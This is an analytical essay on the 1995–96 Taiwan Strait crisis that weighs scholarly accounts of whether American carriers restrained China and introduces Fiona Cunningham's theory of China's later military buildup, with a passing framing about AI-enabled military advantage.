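# The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis and how China responds to American military superiority

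## What happened in the Taiwan Strait in 1995 and 1996

The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis was a confrontation between China, Taiwan and the United States that lasted from July 1995 to March 1996. China fired ballistic missiles into the sea near Taiwan and held large military exercises along its own coast, at first to protest against a visit by Taiwan's president to the United States and later to influence two Taiwanese elections. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers and their escorts towards the island. No fighting broke out, and the crisis ended with Taiwan's presidential election of 23 March.

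The crisis has become a standard example of how China responds to a stronger American military. The usual account is that China held back in 1996 because it expected to lose a fight, then spent decades building weapons to keep American forces away. Scholars dispute both claims, and their dispute bears on the newer question of how China would respond if artificial intelligence gave the United States a comparable military advantage.

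What happened is less contested than why it happened. Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, reconstructed the events from interviews with American officials and Chinese policy analysts. Gunness and Saunders (2022) wrote *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* for the Pentagon at the US National Defense University (NDU). They added newer Chinese memoirs and interviews in Taiwan, and checked them against American diplomatic and intelligence reports from the time. The two accounts differ on a few details, and records from 1996 settle some of them.

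### Taiwan's status and the Cornell visa

Taiwan is an island separated from the Chinese province of Fujian by a strait roughly 100 miles wide. Its dispute with the mainland dates from the Chinese Civil War. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, while the losing government, the Republic of China, withdrew to Taiwan under its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT). The People's Republic holds that Taiwan is part of China, that the People's Republic is China's only lawful government, and that the island must eventually unify with the mainland. The Republic of China's constitution still claims the mainland, but by the 1990s Taiwan's leaders had given up on retaking it and wanted to keep the island's de facto independence.

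American policy sits between these positions. Under its one-China policy, the United States has official relations with the People's Republic and only unofficial ones with Taiwan, and it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. The 1979 Taiwan Relations Act describes any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means as a threat to the peace of the western Pacific. The United States left open whether its forces would fight for the island, a stance known as strategic ambiguity.

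Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president and a native of the island, strained this arrangement when he asked to attend an alumni reunion at Cornell University. A visit by Taiwan's top leader would break more than 25 years of American diplomatic precedent, and in April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa would be inconsistent with unofficial relations. But a KMT-funded institute had hired a Washington lobbying firm for $4.5 million. The Senate voted 97 to 1 in favour of the visit, and the House did so unanimously. On 22 May President Bill Clinton gave way and allowed the visit. At Cornell in June, Lee spoke repeatedly of the "Republic of China on Taiwan". The State Department had received the text of his speech only the day before.

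### Why China turned to force

Gunness and Saunders found broad agreement that Lee's trip triggered the crisis but was not its underlying cause. They name four reasons China turned to force, one of which was that the two governments wanted opposite things from their growing trade and talks. Since 1979, China had pursued what it called peaceful reunification, and it expected closer ties to make unification easier, or even inevitable. Taiwan wanted protection for its investments and a Chinese promise not to use force, with no change to its political status.

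Taiwan's democratization also contributed to the crisis. Martial law and one-party rule had ended, and there was now a legal opposition, including the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Lee was campaigning for a seat at the United Nations and offering foreign aid to countries that would recognize his government. When China's president, Jiang Zemin, proposed talks in January 1995, Lee replied that "two sovereign entities" governed the two sides of the strait and that China should renounce force before any negotiation.

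Chinese leaders also believed that American policy was gradually shifting. President George H. W. Bush had sold Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters in 1992. The Clinton administration had upgraded its unofficial contacts with Taiwanese officials in 1994, and it had now granted the visa despite an earlier assurance that it would not.

The last of the four reasons is Jiang's weak position at home. According to press reports and declassified American intelligence, he at first preferred a diplomatic response, but hardliners in the leadership and in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), pushed him towards a harsher one. *Show of Force* (Scobell 1999) describes an emergency meeting on Taiwan policy in mid-June 1995 at which the country's two most senior generals turned up to demand tougher action. This reason is the least certain of the four, because other scholars think civilian and military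 leaders agreed with each other.

The PLA offered the leadership a range of options. Jiang and Premier Li Peng first reviewed them with the two generals, who were vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA. The party's top committee then chose missile tests, reportedly not unanimously. Missile tests were not the most aggressive option, and missiles were among the few tools China could use at short notice.

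Political scientists call this kind of campaign coercive diplomacy, which means using threats or limited force to make an opponent stop or reverse a policy. China wanted the United States to end what China regarded as tacit support for Taiwanese independence, Taiwan to stop trying to redefine its status, and Taiwanese voters to turn away from Lee. Scobell points out that the method is delicate because the threat has to be credible, but the other side must not mistake it for preparation for an attack.

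### Missiles and exercises in 1995

On 18 July 1995 China announced that it would test missiles in an area of sea north of Taiwan, 80 to 100 miles away depending on the account. Over the next days it fired six DF-15s, short-range ballistic missiles with a range of 600 kilometres, which American sources also call M-9s. Scobell has them leaving Fujian at a rate of two a day on 21, 22 and 23 July. From 15 to 25 August at least 59 naval ships took part in live-fire exercises off Fujian, and aircraft flew 192 sorties. (Ross writes of missile tests in August as well, which the other two accounts do not mention.)

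The American reaction was mild. State Department officials said that the tests did not contribute to peace and stability in the area. On 1 August in Brunei, Christopher handed Qian a letter in which Clinton restated existing policy, and he assured Qian that future visits by Taiwanese leaders would be "personal, unofficial, and rare". China wanted a ban on such visits and a new joint communiqué on Taiwan, to add to the three that already governed US–China relations, but it got neither. Clinton and Jiang nonetheless met in New York on 24 October, and Gunness and Saunders remark that people might remember the crisis as ending there if China had not fired missiles again in March.

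By then the exercises were aimed instead at Taiwan's legislative election of 2 December. The PLA practised amphibious landings in the Yellow Sea in September and October, with Jiang watching. From 31 October to 23 November it ran a larger exercise at the southern end of the strait, where 17,000 troops, 300 naval vessels and two air force divisions rehearsed a landing on Dongshan Island. Chinese officials said openly that they were sending Taiwan a message. In the election the KMT won only 46 percent of the vote and barely kept its majority, while the New Party, which leaned towards unification, won 23 seats. Chinese leaders appear to have concluded that the pressure had worked.

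American officials again said almost nothing in public. Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense who was in Beijing in mid-November, told his hosts privately that the exercises were counterproductive. When a Chinese analyst asked him how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan, he said it would depend on the circumstances. He recalled that in 1950 the United States had said it would stay out of Korea and then entered the war.

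### The March 1996 exercises

In January 1996 Jiang ordered the PLA to plan a bigger exercise ahead of Taiwan's first direct presidential election. Troops began arriving in Fujian on 4 February, and by the end of the month more than 100,000 had gathered there. China announced the missile tests on the morning of 5 March, hours before Li Peng opened the annual session of the national legislature (Koppel, 1996, *China to hold missile tests off Taiwan*, CNN). Ross gives the date as 4 March, which was still the date in Washington.

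Early on 8 March the PLA fired three DF-15s, two towards the southern port of Kaohsiung and one towards the northern port of Keelung. They landed much closer to Taiwan than the missiles fired the previous July. *Chinese Exercise*, by the Taiwanese officers Tsai and Li, reproduces a US Office of Naval Intelligence assessment that put the near edge of the danger area 19 nautical miles from Keelung and 30 from Kaohsiung. According to Scobell, at least one missile passed over the outskirts of Taipei. Ships kept moving in and out of both ports. On 13 March the PLA fired a fourth missile, again towards Kaohsiung. China apparently planned two more tests but did not carry them out, for reasons that remain in dispute.

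The rest of the exercise, which the PLA code-named Strait 961, took place on China's side of the strait. From 12 March, ships, submarines and aircraft used live ammunition to practise winning control of the sea and air near Dongshan and Nan'ao islands. The exercise was to end with a landing by all three services from 18 to 25 March on Haitan Island, which lies at the northern end of the strait and has terrain like Taiwan's. Bad weather limited the troops to some helicopter landings, artillery fire and small amphibious drills. Jiang's visit, planned for 19 March, did not take place.

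Scobell puts the total force at about 150,000 troops, 260 aircraft and 40 naval vessels, though Gunness and Saunders caution that not all of them took part. The naval intelligence analysts thought the whole sequence followed an invasion plan they had first noticed in a Chinese staff exercise in 1994.

### The American decision

American officials had known the outline of the March exercise since early December, and the Pentagon had drawn up possible responses. In late February General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Clinton on these responses, which ranged up to the possible use of nuclear weapons. Several people present remember Clinton saying, "We've got to do all we can to avoid this."

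Hardly anyone in Washington expected an invasion. The main intelligence agencies agreed that China was staging a show of force, and Secretary of Defense William Perry said publicly that attacking Taiwan would be "a dumb thing" to do. Gunness and Saunders record one dissenter, the national intelligence officer for warning, who suspected that China was trying to close Taiwan's ports. Senior officials worried instead that a missile might go astray, and that if the United States did nothing, China and America's Asian allies would stop believing in U.S. commitments.

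Liu Huaqiu, a senior Chinese diplomat, was in Washington for prearranged talks on the day of the first launches. According to Scobell, China had sent him to make sure the Clinton administration knew that China was planning only exercises and missile tests. Perry, Christopher and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, had dinner with Liu on the evening of 7 March, Washington time, and Perry warned him that military action against Taiwan would have "grave consequences". Liu replied that China had no intention of attacking, but the Americans were not sure whether to believe him.

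Perry left the dinner convinced that the United States needed its own show of force. According to Ross, he first wanted to send a carrier battle group (an aircraft carrier with its escorting warships, submarines and aircraft) through the Taiwan Strait. Officials at the State Department and the National Security Council wanted something less provocative, and Shalikashvili preferred to keep the carriers farther from China's coastal weapons. Perry accepted a more cautious plan, and over breakfast in his office, he, Lake, Christopher, Shalikashvili and the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, agreed to recommend sending two carrier groups that would stay near Taiwan but outside the strait. They wanted the second carrier to strengthen the message, and they kept both groups out of the strait to avoid starting a fight.

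Gunness and Saunders date that breakfast to 9 March and say that Clinton approved the plan the same day; Ross dates it to 10 March. The earlier date fits the record better. In *Perry Says Second Carrier Task Force Moving to Taiwan*, a report for the Pentagon's news service, Kozaryn (1996) reports that Perry said he met Lake and Christopher before he left for Latin America on 9 March. The public announcement about the second carrier came on 10 March.

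Ross describes the American move as deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to start something by threatening punishment or failure. In his view, China was trying to change other governments' policies, while the United States was protecting its reputation and discouraging future attacks. Ross concedes that the distinction is not clean. China also wanted to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, and Scobell describes the exercises largely as deterrence.

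Taiwan had no part in the decision to send the carriers, and its government heard about it just before the press did. On 11 March Lake's deputy, Sandy Berger, met Lee's security adviser secretly in New York to explain the deployment and to ask Taiwan to call off its own exercises. The Taiwanese agreed to delay them. At a separate meeting, a Pentagon official told a visiting Taiwanese general not to "fire the first shot".

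### Where the carriers went

The carrier *Independence* arrived first. Gunness and Saunders write that it came from a port visit in the Philippines, but Perry said at the time that it "was up in Okinawa", the Japanese island north-east of Taiwan, and Ross agrees. Its group included two destroyers, the frigate *McClusky* and the cruiser *Bunker Hill*, which could track the Chinese missiles in flight. According to the frigate's entry in the U.S. Navy's *Command History for 1996* (1997), the *McClusky* operated with the carrier from 10 to 12 March and then stayed in the Philippine Sea, east of Taiwan, until 28 March. The carrier lay about 100 miles off Taiwan's east coast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in About-Face, Plans More War Games*, and its fighters flew twice a day to positions above the strait to watch the exercises.

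*Nimitz* set out from the Persian Gulf with a cruiser, two destroyers, a frigate and supply ships. The announcement suggested that reinforcements were hurrying to the scene, but an American official told Ross that the group had orders to sail at a deliberate pace. According to Ross, it came close to the Philippines but never reached the immediate area of Taiwan, and Chinese leaders knew that it was moving slowly. Gunness and Saunders also place it near the Philippines, south of Taiwan. Hill, a naval officer, has written in an online forum that *Nimitz* relieved *Independence* off eastern Taiwan. Hill's post is weaker evidence than the two studies, but it leaves some doubt about how close the ship came to Taiwan.

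Neither of the two carriers sailed through the Taiwan Strait in March 1996, though many people believe both did. Planners considered this and rejected it, and every detailed account places the ships east or south of the island. The belief may come partly from an earlier voyage. On 19 December 1995 *Nimitz* passed through the strait. According to Ross, it was the first American carrier to do so since the United States and the People's Republic established relations in 1979. (A U.S. Navy profile of the ship calls it the first warship to cross since 1976.) Officials told Ross that this was an unpublicised detour around bad weather and that they thought Chinese leaders had not noticed it. It became news only in late January, when Taiwan's government told the press.

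The two groups did not enter the strait, but *The Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1996* (Porch, 1999) calls their deployment the most significant naval display in the area since the 1950s. Perry said the deployment showed that the United States had a national interest in the region's security and the forces to back it. Qian replied that the Americans had perhaps forgotten that Taiwan was "a part of China and not a protectorate of the U.S." (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Carrier Off Taiwan Trails Analysts’ Worries in Its Wake*).

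Lee won the election on 23 March with 54 percent of the vote according to Gunness and Saunders, or 52 percent according to Ross. The DPP's candidate took 21 percent, and the candidate closest to favouring unification took 15 percent. Two days later the Chinese exercises ended and the troops went back to their bases.

### What the PLA could and could not do

China's forces were far larger than Taiwan's, but Scobell explains why the totals overstated their strength. To invade, the PLA would have had to carry hundreds of thousands of soldiers across the strait, and it had far too few landing craft, which led to jokes about a "million-man swim". Taiwan's aircraft and warships were more modern, Chinese pilots had too little training, and many of the PLA's planes and ships probably did not work. The PLA had some newer equipment, including Russian Su-27 fighters, which flew in the March exercise.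 But the American naval analysts judged that the PLA could not keep a large force supplied through intense fighting.

American and Taiwanese intelligence services separately reached much the same conclusion, that the PLA could neither invade nor blockade Taiwan but could do damage in smaller ways. China was clearly ahead of Taiwan only in missiles, and conventionally armed missiles might have put the island's airfields out of action. The PLA could also have seized one of the small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, perhaps overnight. American analysts thought this unlikely because it would bring little military gain and a significant risk of a wider war. Taiwanese officers took the danger more seriously. They stocked the island of Wuqiu with a year's supplies, and at one point believed they had specific intelligence of a plan to take another island, Dongju.

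Against the United States the gap was wider still. Such a gap is called overmatch, meaning military superiority so large that the weaker side expects to lose a direct fight. Chinese leaders knew about it before the American carriers arrived. PLA officers say that they gave Jiang a frank account of what their forces could and could not do, and when the leadership chose the missile tests in the summer of 1995, it already understood that a war across the strait would be very damaging and would probably fail, both because the PLA was weak and because the United States was likely to intervene. The PLA's weakness would have been a reason to expect this even without American intervention.

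The United States had superior conventional forces, but China had nuclear weapons that could reach American territory. In January 1996 a senior Chinese general, Xiong Guangkai, reminded a visiting former American official, Charles Freeman, that the United States had threatened China with nuclear strikes in the 1950s, when China could not hit back. Xiong said that China now could, and that Americans cared "a lot more about Los Angeles than Taipei".

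## Whether the carriers restrained China

China's leaders knew in 1995 that American forces were far stronger than their own, and they held their exercises anyway. It is harder to tell whether China scaled back its plans after learning that two carrier groups were on their way.

If the carriers restrained China, that was compliance, which here means giving up or cutting short an action because of the other side's superior force. It requires that China planned to do something, dropped the plan, and did so because of the carriers. A state that stops because it has finished, because of bad weather, or in return for a concession has not complied. These cases look much alike from outside, which is why scholars who agree on the events of March 1996 still disagree about what the carriers achieved.

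### Three accounts of the outcome

One account is that superior force made China back down. Ross reports that over dinner on 7 March, William Perry told the Chinese envoy Liu Huaqiu that the United States had "more than enough military capability" to protect its interests in the region, and that China would be making a serious mistake if it continued the missile tests. Perry later explained the deployment, in a 1999 book with his Pentagon colleague Ashton Carter and elsewhere, as a way to show the resolve behind American policy. Others go further and say that it worked. *China, Taiwan*, a 1997 Los Angeles Times column, says that "Beijing backed down". *The Third Taiwan Strait Crisis*, in The National Interest, says that American intervention probably averted the crisis, and that a "humbled" China did not try the same thing again.

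The case for this view is that the American response surprised China. The United States had barely reacted to the exercises of 1995, and Gunness and Saunders write that the PLA seems to have concluded that the American military would probably not respond to the March exercises either. According to Scobell, China thought the United States might send one carrier group and was surprised by two. The balance of forces was the same on 13 March as it had been on 8 March, but China now had evidence that the United States would use its forces. In the two weeks that followed, China fired one more missile, left Taiwan's outlying islands alone and sent its troops home.

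The argument depends on American will, and some people who favour firmness think the United States showed too little of it. In *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Crisis*, Bosco, a former China desk officer at the Pentagon, writes that China threatened the carriers with a "sea of fire" if they entered the strait and that Washington then turned them around. This is almost certainly wrong, since American officials had ruled out entering the strait before they sent the ships. A Chinese scholar, Su Ge, repeated a similar story in which Chinese submarines forced *Independence* to move 100 miles farther from the coast. Ross traced that story to a Chinese-language newspaper in New York, and all the American officials he spoke to rejected it.

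A second group of writers holds that China coerced the United States. Ross names John Garver and Arthur Waldron, who by his summary argue that China's show of force pushed the Clinton administration to reverse the improvement in its relations with Taiwan and oppose Taiwanese independence, and that the United States therefore needed a tougher policy. Scobell also calls the crisis a largely successful case of coercive diplomacy. By his standard, coercive diplomacy fails if war breaks out or if the opponent does not change its behaviour, and he finds that China avoided both. On this view the carriers hardly mattered, because China never meant to fight them and got most of the political changes it wanted.

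Garver may not belong entirely in this group. According to the publisher's description of Garver's *Face Off*, China eventually "adopted a more cautious stance" and the crisis passed, but the episode was also the first Chinese nuclear coercion of the United States. Garver may therefore believe both that China became more careful and that the United States gave ground.

Ross argues that both countries could succeed because China wanted changes in policy and the United States wanted to protect its reputation. In his account, China got the United States to restrain Taiwan again, and the United States convinced China and its own Asian allies that it would still use force in the region. He concludes that the confrontation was unnecessary, since both governments were content to return to the arrangement that existed before Lee's visit to Cornell.

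### What China did once the carriers were on their way

Ross and those who say that China coerced Washington both expect China to carry out its programme in March and stop once it has made its point, though Ross allows for some extra caution because of the carriers. They disagree about how far the United States gave way, which only the following years can show. The events of March therefore mainly test a third claim, that force made China back down.

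The absence of an attack is weak evidence that the carriers restrained China, because nobody has found a plan for one. Liu's assurance that China would not attack came before the decision to send ships, and American intelligence already expected only a show of force. Taiwan's intelligence services agreed, and they had two high-level informants inside the PLA's General Logistics Department who, according to Gunness and Saunders, described both the PLA's political instructions and its exercise plans. Taiwanese officials did obtain PLA reports that proposed seizing a small island, which the carriers might have deterred, but the proposal was for a response if Taiwan retaliated during the crisis, and Taiwan did not retaliate.

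The exercises are more informative. On 9 March China announced live-fire air and naval exercises, which began as planned on 12 March, after the United States had announced the carrier deployment. On 15 March, with *Independence* already off Taiwan, China announced the landing exercise on Haitan Island, within ten nautical miles of Taiwan-held islands. If the carriers had made China back down completely, it would probably have postponed or scaled back these exercises, or at least not announced a new one. Instead, it appeared to be following a programme whose outline American officials had known since December.

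This counts against the general claim that China backed down, but not against a narrower version of it. The exercises took place on China's side of the strait and the carriers stayed on the far side of Taiwan, so neither force obstructed the other. Ross adds that once the ships had their orders, the Clinton administration thought its credibility was secure. Apart from Perry's boasting about the "best damn navy in the world", it watched the remaining exercises without trying to stop them.

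The missile tests were different, because Perry had told Liu that China should not continue them. China fired again on 13 March, three days after the announcement about the second carrier. Gunness and Saunders note that the official biography of Zhang Wannian, the general who commanded the exercises, instead lists two launches on 8 March and two on 11 March, while other accounts list three and then one. Both versions total four launches, and in both China fired after Perry's warning, so it did not do what he had asked.

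The last launch could still have been a way to save face. China aimed it at the zone off Kaohsiung, which it had already used, and then stopped with days left in the closure period it had set for the tests. A Taiwanese broadcaster reported that this missile carried a dummy warhead, which would make it a milder gesture, but Zhang's biography describes the March missiles as carrying live warheads. The closure period also only limited when China could fire and did not commit it to firing until the last day.

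### The missiles China did not fire

The best evidence that the carriers may have restrained China is a pair of missile tests that it apparently planned but did not carry out. The source is a footnote in which Ross cites an interview with Robert Suettinger, then director of Asian affairs at the National Security Council. According to the note, China did not fire into a closure zone on the east side of Taiwan. These would have been the most provocative tests in the plan because the missiles would have flown directly over the island. Ross also cites the journalist Patrick Tyler, who wrote that China had prepared "more than a dozen missiles".

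Other details fit the idea that China held something back. Scobell finds it credible that Chinese officers wanted to fire between two and eighteen more missiles in March. He points out that the 1996 exercises were larger than those of 1995 in almost every respect (more troops, ships and aircraft, and targets closer to Taiwan), but China fired only four missiles, down from six the summer before. The carriers could plausibly have mattered here and not elsewhere because *Independence* was east of Taiwan, so missiles that crossed the island would have come down on the same side as the American ships.

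Each of these points has a weakness. Officers' wishes do not show that China had a plan, and the leadership may have turned down a request for more missiles before any carrier sailed. The eastern zone is also puzzling, because Ross describes only two target areas in his main text, off Keelung and off Kaohsiung, as do Gunness and Saunders. The zone in Suettinger's account may have been part of a plan that China never published, or it may be a loose description of the zone off Keelung, at the island's north-eastern end. Firing missiles over Taiwan would not have been entirely new either, since at least one of the missiles China fired passed over the outskirts of Taipei.

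Even if the plan was exactly as Suettinger described it, we don't know why China dropped it. Ross offers two explanations without choosing between them: Chinese leaders had decided that the earlier tests had achieved their political purpose, or the American show of force had made them more cautious, or both. Dropping the most dangerous tests first would fit either explanation, since a government that had already made its point would also have no reason to take its largest risk. A dated cancellation order that gave a reason would distinguish between the two, but none has come to light.

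The shortened landing exercise, by contrast, should not count as evidence that the carriers restrained China, because bad weather was the cause. Gunness and Saunders take this explanation from American naval intelligence analysts, who had no motive to help China save face. Anyone who only compared China's plans with what it did would mistake the change for the largest retreat of the crisis.

### What Chinese participants have said

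Testimony from the people who ran the exercises could be better evidence than any count of missiles, but little of it concerns the days after 10 March. Gunness and Saunders used Zhang's biography, which the PLA's press published in 2011, and a memoir by Qian Qichen, China's foreign minister during the crisis. Their account of the March launches takes dates and details from the biography, but no reason for stopping at four missiles. The PLA would be unlikely to describe a retreat in a biography of one of its commanders anyway.

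Qian's memoir is useful mainly for what it says about 1995. He writes that future visits by Taiwan's leaders concerned China most, and that Peter Tarnoff, an American undersecretary of state, came to Beijing in August 1995 and offered restrictions on such visits that were concrete enough to leave China largely satisfied. According to American accounts, Tarnoff only repeated what Warren Christopher had said in Brunei. Ross reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said at the time that normal relations still depended on whether the United States would act on its commitments, which suggests that China was not satisfied. If Qian is right, China had its main American concession seven months before the carriers sailed, and the March exercises were aimed chiefly at Taiwan. It would then make sense for the exercises to end just after Taiwan's election, regardless of what the US Navy did.

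Ross came closest to the decision-makers. Between 1996 and 2000 he interviewed analysts in Beijing who advised the government and often attended its meetings. They told him that the carriers had surprised many Chinese leaders. Some policymakers were angry because China had already promised not to attack, and they thought the United States had sent the ships to humiliate it. But the analysts did not describe the crisis as a defeat. They said the leaders accepted its harmful effects because milder measures would not have gotten Washington's attention. In June 1996 Premier Li Peng said that Americans "have come to realize the importance of China".

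These interviews are good evidence that the carriers changed what Chinese leaders believed about the United States. They are weaker evidence about why the missile tests ended, because Ross's sources were advisers, not commanders, and because a government is likely to call its policy a success whether it finished what it planned or backed down.

### Restraint from 1996 to 2000

If China learned a lesson from the carriers, its behavior over the next few years should have reflected it. At first Lee gave China little to respond to. Right after the election, Taiwan postponed live-fire exercises on Matsu, a group of islands close to the mainland, and Lee said a "full agenda" would keep him from travelling abroad. But Taiwan soon resumed its campaign for a seat at the United Nations, and its senior officials began stopping in the United States again on their way to other countries.

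In July 1999 Lee described relations between Taiwan and the mainland as a "special state-to-state relationship", and his aides explained that Taiwan could no longer adhere to the one-China formula. This was at least as serious a challenge to Beijing as his speech at Cornell. In January 1999 Scobell had counted the crisis as a Chinese success partly because Taiwan had moderated its words and deeds. Lee's statement six months later went further than before, which weakens that part of Scobell's verdict.

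China responded in 1999 by cancelling a meeting between the two sides' senior negotiators, holding large exercises in Fujian and repeatedly sending military aircraft across the middle of the strait. It did not fire missiles near Taiwan's ports. An advocate of firmness would expect this milder response, and The National Interest holds that China did not resort to similar intimidation again. That slightly overstates China's restraint, because the flights carried a risk that China had avoided in 1996. Scobell explains that China used missiles that year to keep Chinese and Taiwanese forces apart, whereas flights across the midline bring them closer together.

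The American reaction had changed as well. In 1995 the United States had let Lee visit and then refused to discuss new commitments on Taiwan. In 1999, Ross reports, Clinton immediately called Jiang Zemin to reassure him that the one-China policy stood. The State Department held Lee responsible for the breakdown in talks, and Clinton postponed a visit to Taiwan by Pentagon officials who were to discuss arms sales. When Clinton met Jiang in September, he warned him not to use force but also said that Lee's statement had made things harder for both their countries. China had fired missiles in 1996 partly to make Washington restrain Lee, and in 1999 Washington was doing so within days. China's response in 1999 could therefore be explained either by fear of the carriers or by the lack of any need for missiles.

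China's restraint after Chen Shui-bian's election in March 2000 is no clearer as evidence that the carriers deterred it. Chen belonged to the pro-independence DPP, and his victory was the outcome China had most wanted to prevent in 1996. An article in The National Interest attributes China's restraint to lessons from the earlier crisis. But Ross points out that Chen had to abandon his support for independence in order to win. A second National Interest article, *The Stability of Deterrence in the Taiwan Strait*, describes the arrangement as a triangle. China is deterred as long as American power is engaged and Taiwan does not declare independence, while Chinese threats deter Taiwan from declaring it. Both conditions held in 2000. Taiwan has never formally declared independence, so whether American power alone could restrain China remains untested.

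### Whether American concessions bought the restraint

The main rival explanation is that China held back in return for American concessions. American conduct did change. In January 1996 the White House twice overrode Chinese objections to let Taiwan's vice-president, Li Yuan-zu, pass through the United States, and it approved overnight stays in San Francisco, Miami and Los Angeles. A year later it let his successor, Lien Chan, pass through on condition that he did nothing in public. When Lien's spokesman met reporters at Los Angeles airport, the White House made Lien cut his stay short. In September 1997 the United States let Lee stop in Hawaii but told him not to arrange meetings with state officials there.

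Summits followed the same pattern. In 1995 the administration had refused Jiang a state visit and insisted that Taiwan should not dominate the agenda. In July 1996 Anthony Lake suggested in Beijing that the two presidents exchange visits, and in November they agreed. At the Washington summit in October 1997, Clinton gave Jiang the assurances that became known as the "three noes": the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership in the United Nations and other organisations that require statehood. American officials then repeated them in public. On 30 June 1998, at an open forum in Shanghai, Clinton became the first American president to state them publicly.

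Whether the three noes were a real concession depends on whether they are compared with earlier private promises or earlier public ones. Ross writes that they contained nothing new about actual policy, because presidents since Richard Nixon had privately given China similar assurances. The Cato Institute's *Let Taiwan Defend Itself*, written soon after the Shanghai statement, compares them with the earlier public position and says that Clinton changed policy in a "subtle but significant way". It says that before 1998 the United States had only declined to challenge the claim that Taiwan was part of China, and that it was now signalling hostility to the idea of an independent Taiwan. Both comparisons are fair. In one respect, the public words were weaker than the private ones. Clinton's confidential letter to Jiang in August 1995 had said that the United States "opposed" independence, but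 by 1997 its position was only that it did not support independence.

In exchange for the Shanghai statement, China let Clinton give an unedited speech on Chinese television and agreed that the two countries would not target each other with nuclear weapons. It also failed to get the assurances into an official summit document, or to get the fourth communiqué on Taiwan that it had wanted since 1995. Saying that China "coerced" the United States in 1997 and 1998 is therefore too strong, though Ross makes a good case that the crisis put Taiwan back on the summit agenda.

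The concessions cannot explain why China ended its missile tests in March 1996, since most of the concessions came a year or more later. The one possible exception is Sandy Berger's secret meeting with Lee's security adviser on 11 March, at which Berger also asked Taiwan to curtail its campaign to join the United Nations and its lobbying of Congress. One American official told Gunness and Saunders that the Chinese embassy was informed of the reason for the meeting and did not complain, but the official did not say when the embassy was informed. If it was within a day or two, China knew at about the time it stopped firing that the United States was restraining Taiwan.

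The concessions explain China's caution in the later years, above all in 1999, as much as the carriers do. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Reflections on 25 Years Ago* also stresses China's economic dependence on the United States. In 1996 China was still five years away from joining the World Trade Organization and needed American support to get in. That gave it a reason to avoid a second crisis throughout this period. But it had the same reason for caution in March 1996 and fired missiles anyway, so trade alone cannot explain why it behaved differently afterwards.

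China may also have stopped threatening Taiwanese voters because it concluded that the threats did not work, rather than because it yielded to superior force. The National Interest cites historians who think the missiles raised Lee's vote by 5 percentage points. According to Ross, many Chinese analysts believe the carriers also helped Lee, because they looked like American support for his candidacy.

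### How much compliance the evidence supports

China apparently left two missiles unfired in March 1996. That is the most restraint that can be attributed to the carriers, and it is about as likely that China had finished firing. It carried out the rest of its programme, except where the weather interfered, and there is no sign that it gave up an attack or a blockade. American superiority may have had more effect before the crisis than during it, by adding to Chinese leaders' doubts about a war over Taiwan, but those doubts did not stop the missile tests.

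The evidence for a lasting effect is better, though it concerns beliefs more than conduct. Ross found that after 1996 Chinese policymakers assumed the United States would almost certainly intervene if China used force against Taiwan, even if Taiwan had provoked the conflict by declaring independence. They began to look for ways to punish Taiwan that were less likely to bring in the Americans. A few well-informed Chinese, including the scholars Shi Yinhong and Ye Zicheng in 1999 articles, even questioned whether a declaration of independence had to mean war. This is the clearest sign that American power made China more cautious, but the discussion was quiet and limited, and China never gave up its claim to Taiwan or its right to use force. Because the PLA expected American intervention, it also started planning for a war against the United States.

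## The case that the crisis set off China's buildup

The most careful case that the crisis set off China's buildup is in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham's 2025 book on Chinese military strategy. She argues that the crisis exposed a weakness that Chinese leaders wanted to fix quickly, and that their hurry explains which weapons they chose. The decision she traces to the crisis dates from December 1995, three months before two American carrier groups sailed. Her account therefore differs from the popular one, in which the carriers humiliated China and China then began a counter-mobilization, meaning a sustained effort by the weaker side to cancel the stronger side's advantage.

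### How Cunningham's theory works

The theory starts from a problem that any nuclear-armed state faces when it wants to use force against another. It has to apply enough pressure to get its way without setting off a nuclear war. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a UCLA recording of a talk about the book, Cunningham calls this the limited war dilemma. Since the Cold War, the United States has dealt with it by keeping conventional forces strong enough to win outright, while Pakistan and Russia threaten to use nuclear weapons first. The theory is meant to explain why China did neither.

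The process begins with what Cunningham calls a leverage deficit. A crisis or conflict shows a government that its forces are wrong for the war or opponent it now expects. If it does nothing, it will have to choose in the next dispute between humiliating concessions and a war it would probably lose. Without such a shock, she argues in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, leaders carry on with their existing modernization plans. If she is right, new weapons meant for coercion should follow crises, which makes the theory testable.

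The government next looks for a remedy, and in China's case two things mattered, speed and credibility. Conventional forces able to defeat the United States would have taken decades to build even if all went well. General Zhang Wannian, who commanded the March 1996 exercises, warned that the PLA's conventional forces were weak and its money limited. A threat to use nuclear weapons first would have been quicker, since China already had the weapons, but it was hard to believe. Zhu Guangya, a scientist who had overseen the design of China's nuclear weapons, doubted that it would work against an opponent with nuclear weapons of its own. It would also have meant dropping the promise China made at its first nuclear test in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. (Xiong Guangkai's remark about Los Angeles was consistent with that promise, because he was talking about hitting back.)

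That left precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons, which Cunningham calls information-age weapons. They suit threats of escalation because they can do widespread damage that is hard to defend against, and because using them crosses a line that both sides in a limited war would recognize. They are also entangled with nuclear forces, because some Chinese missiles can carry either kind of warhead and an attack on satellites or computer networks might disable systems that an opponent's nuclear forces depend on. China can therefore raise the risk of nuclear war without making a nuclear threat, and leave its opponent to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham uses the term strategic substitution for relying on these weapons instead of nuclear first use or conventional victory.

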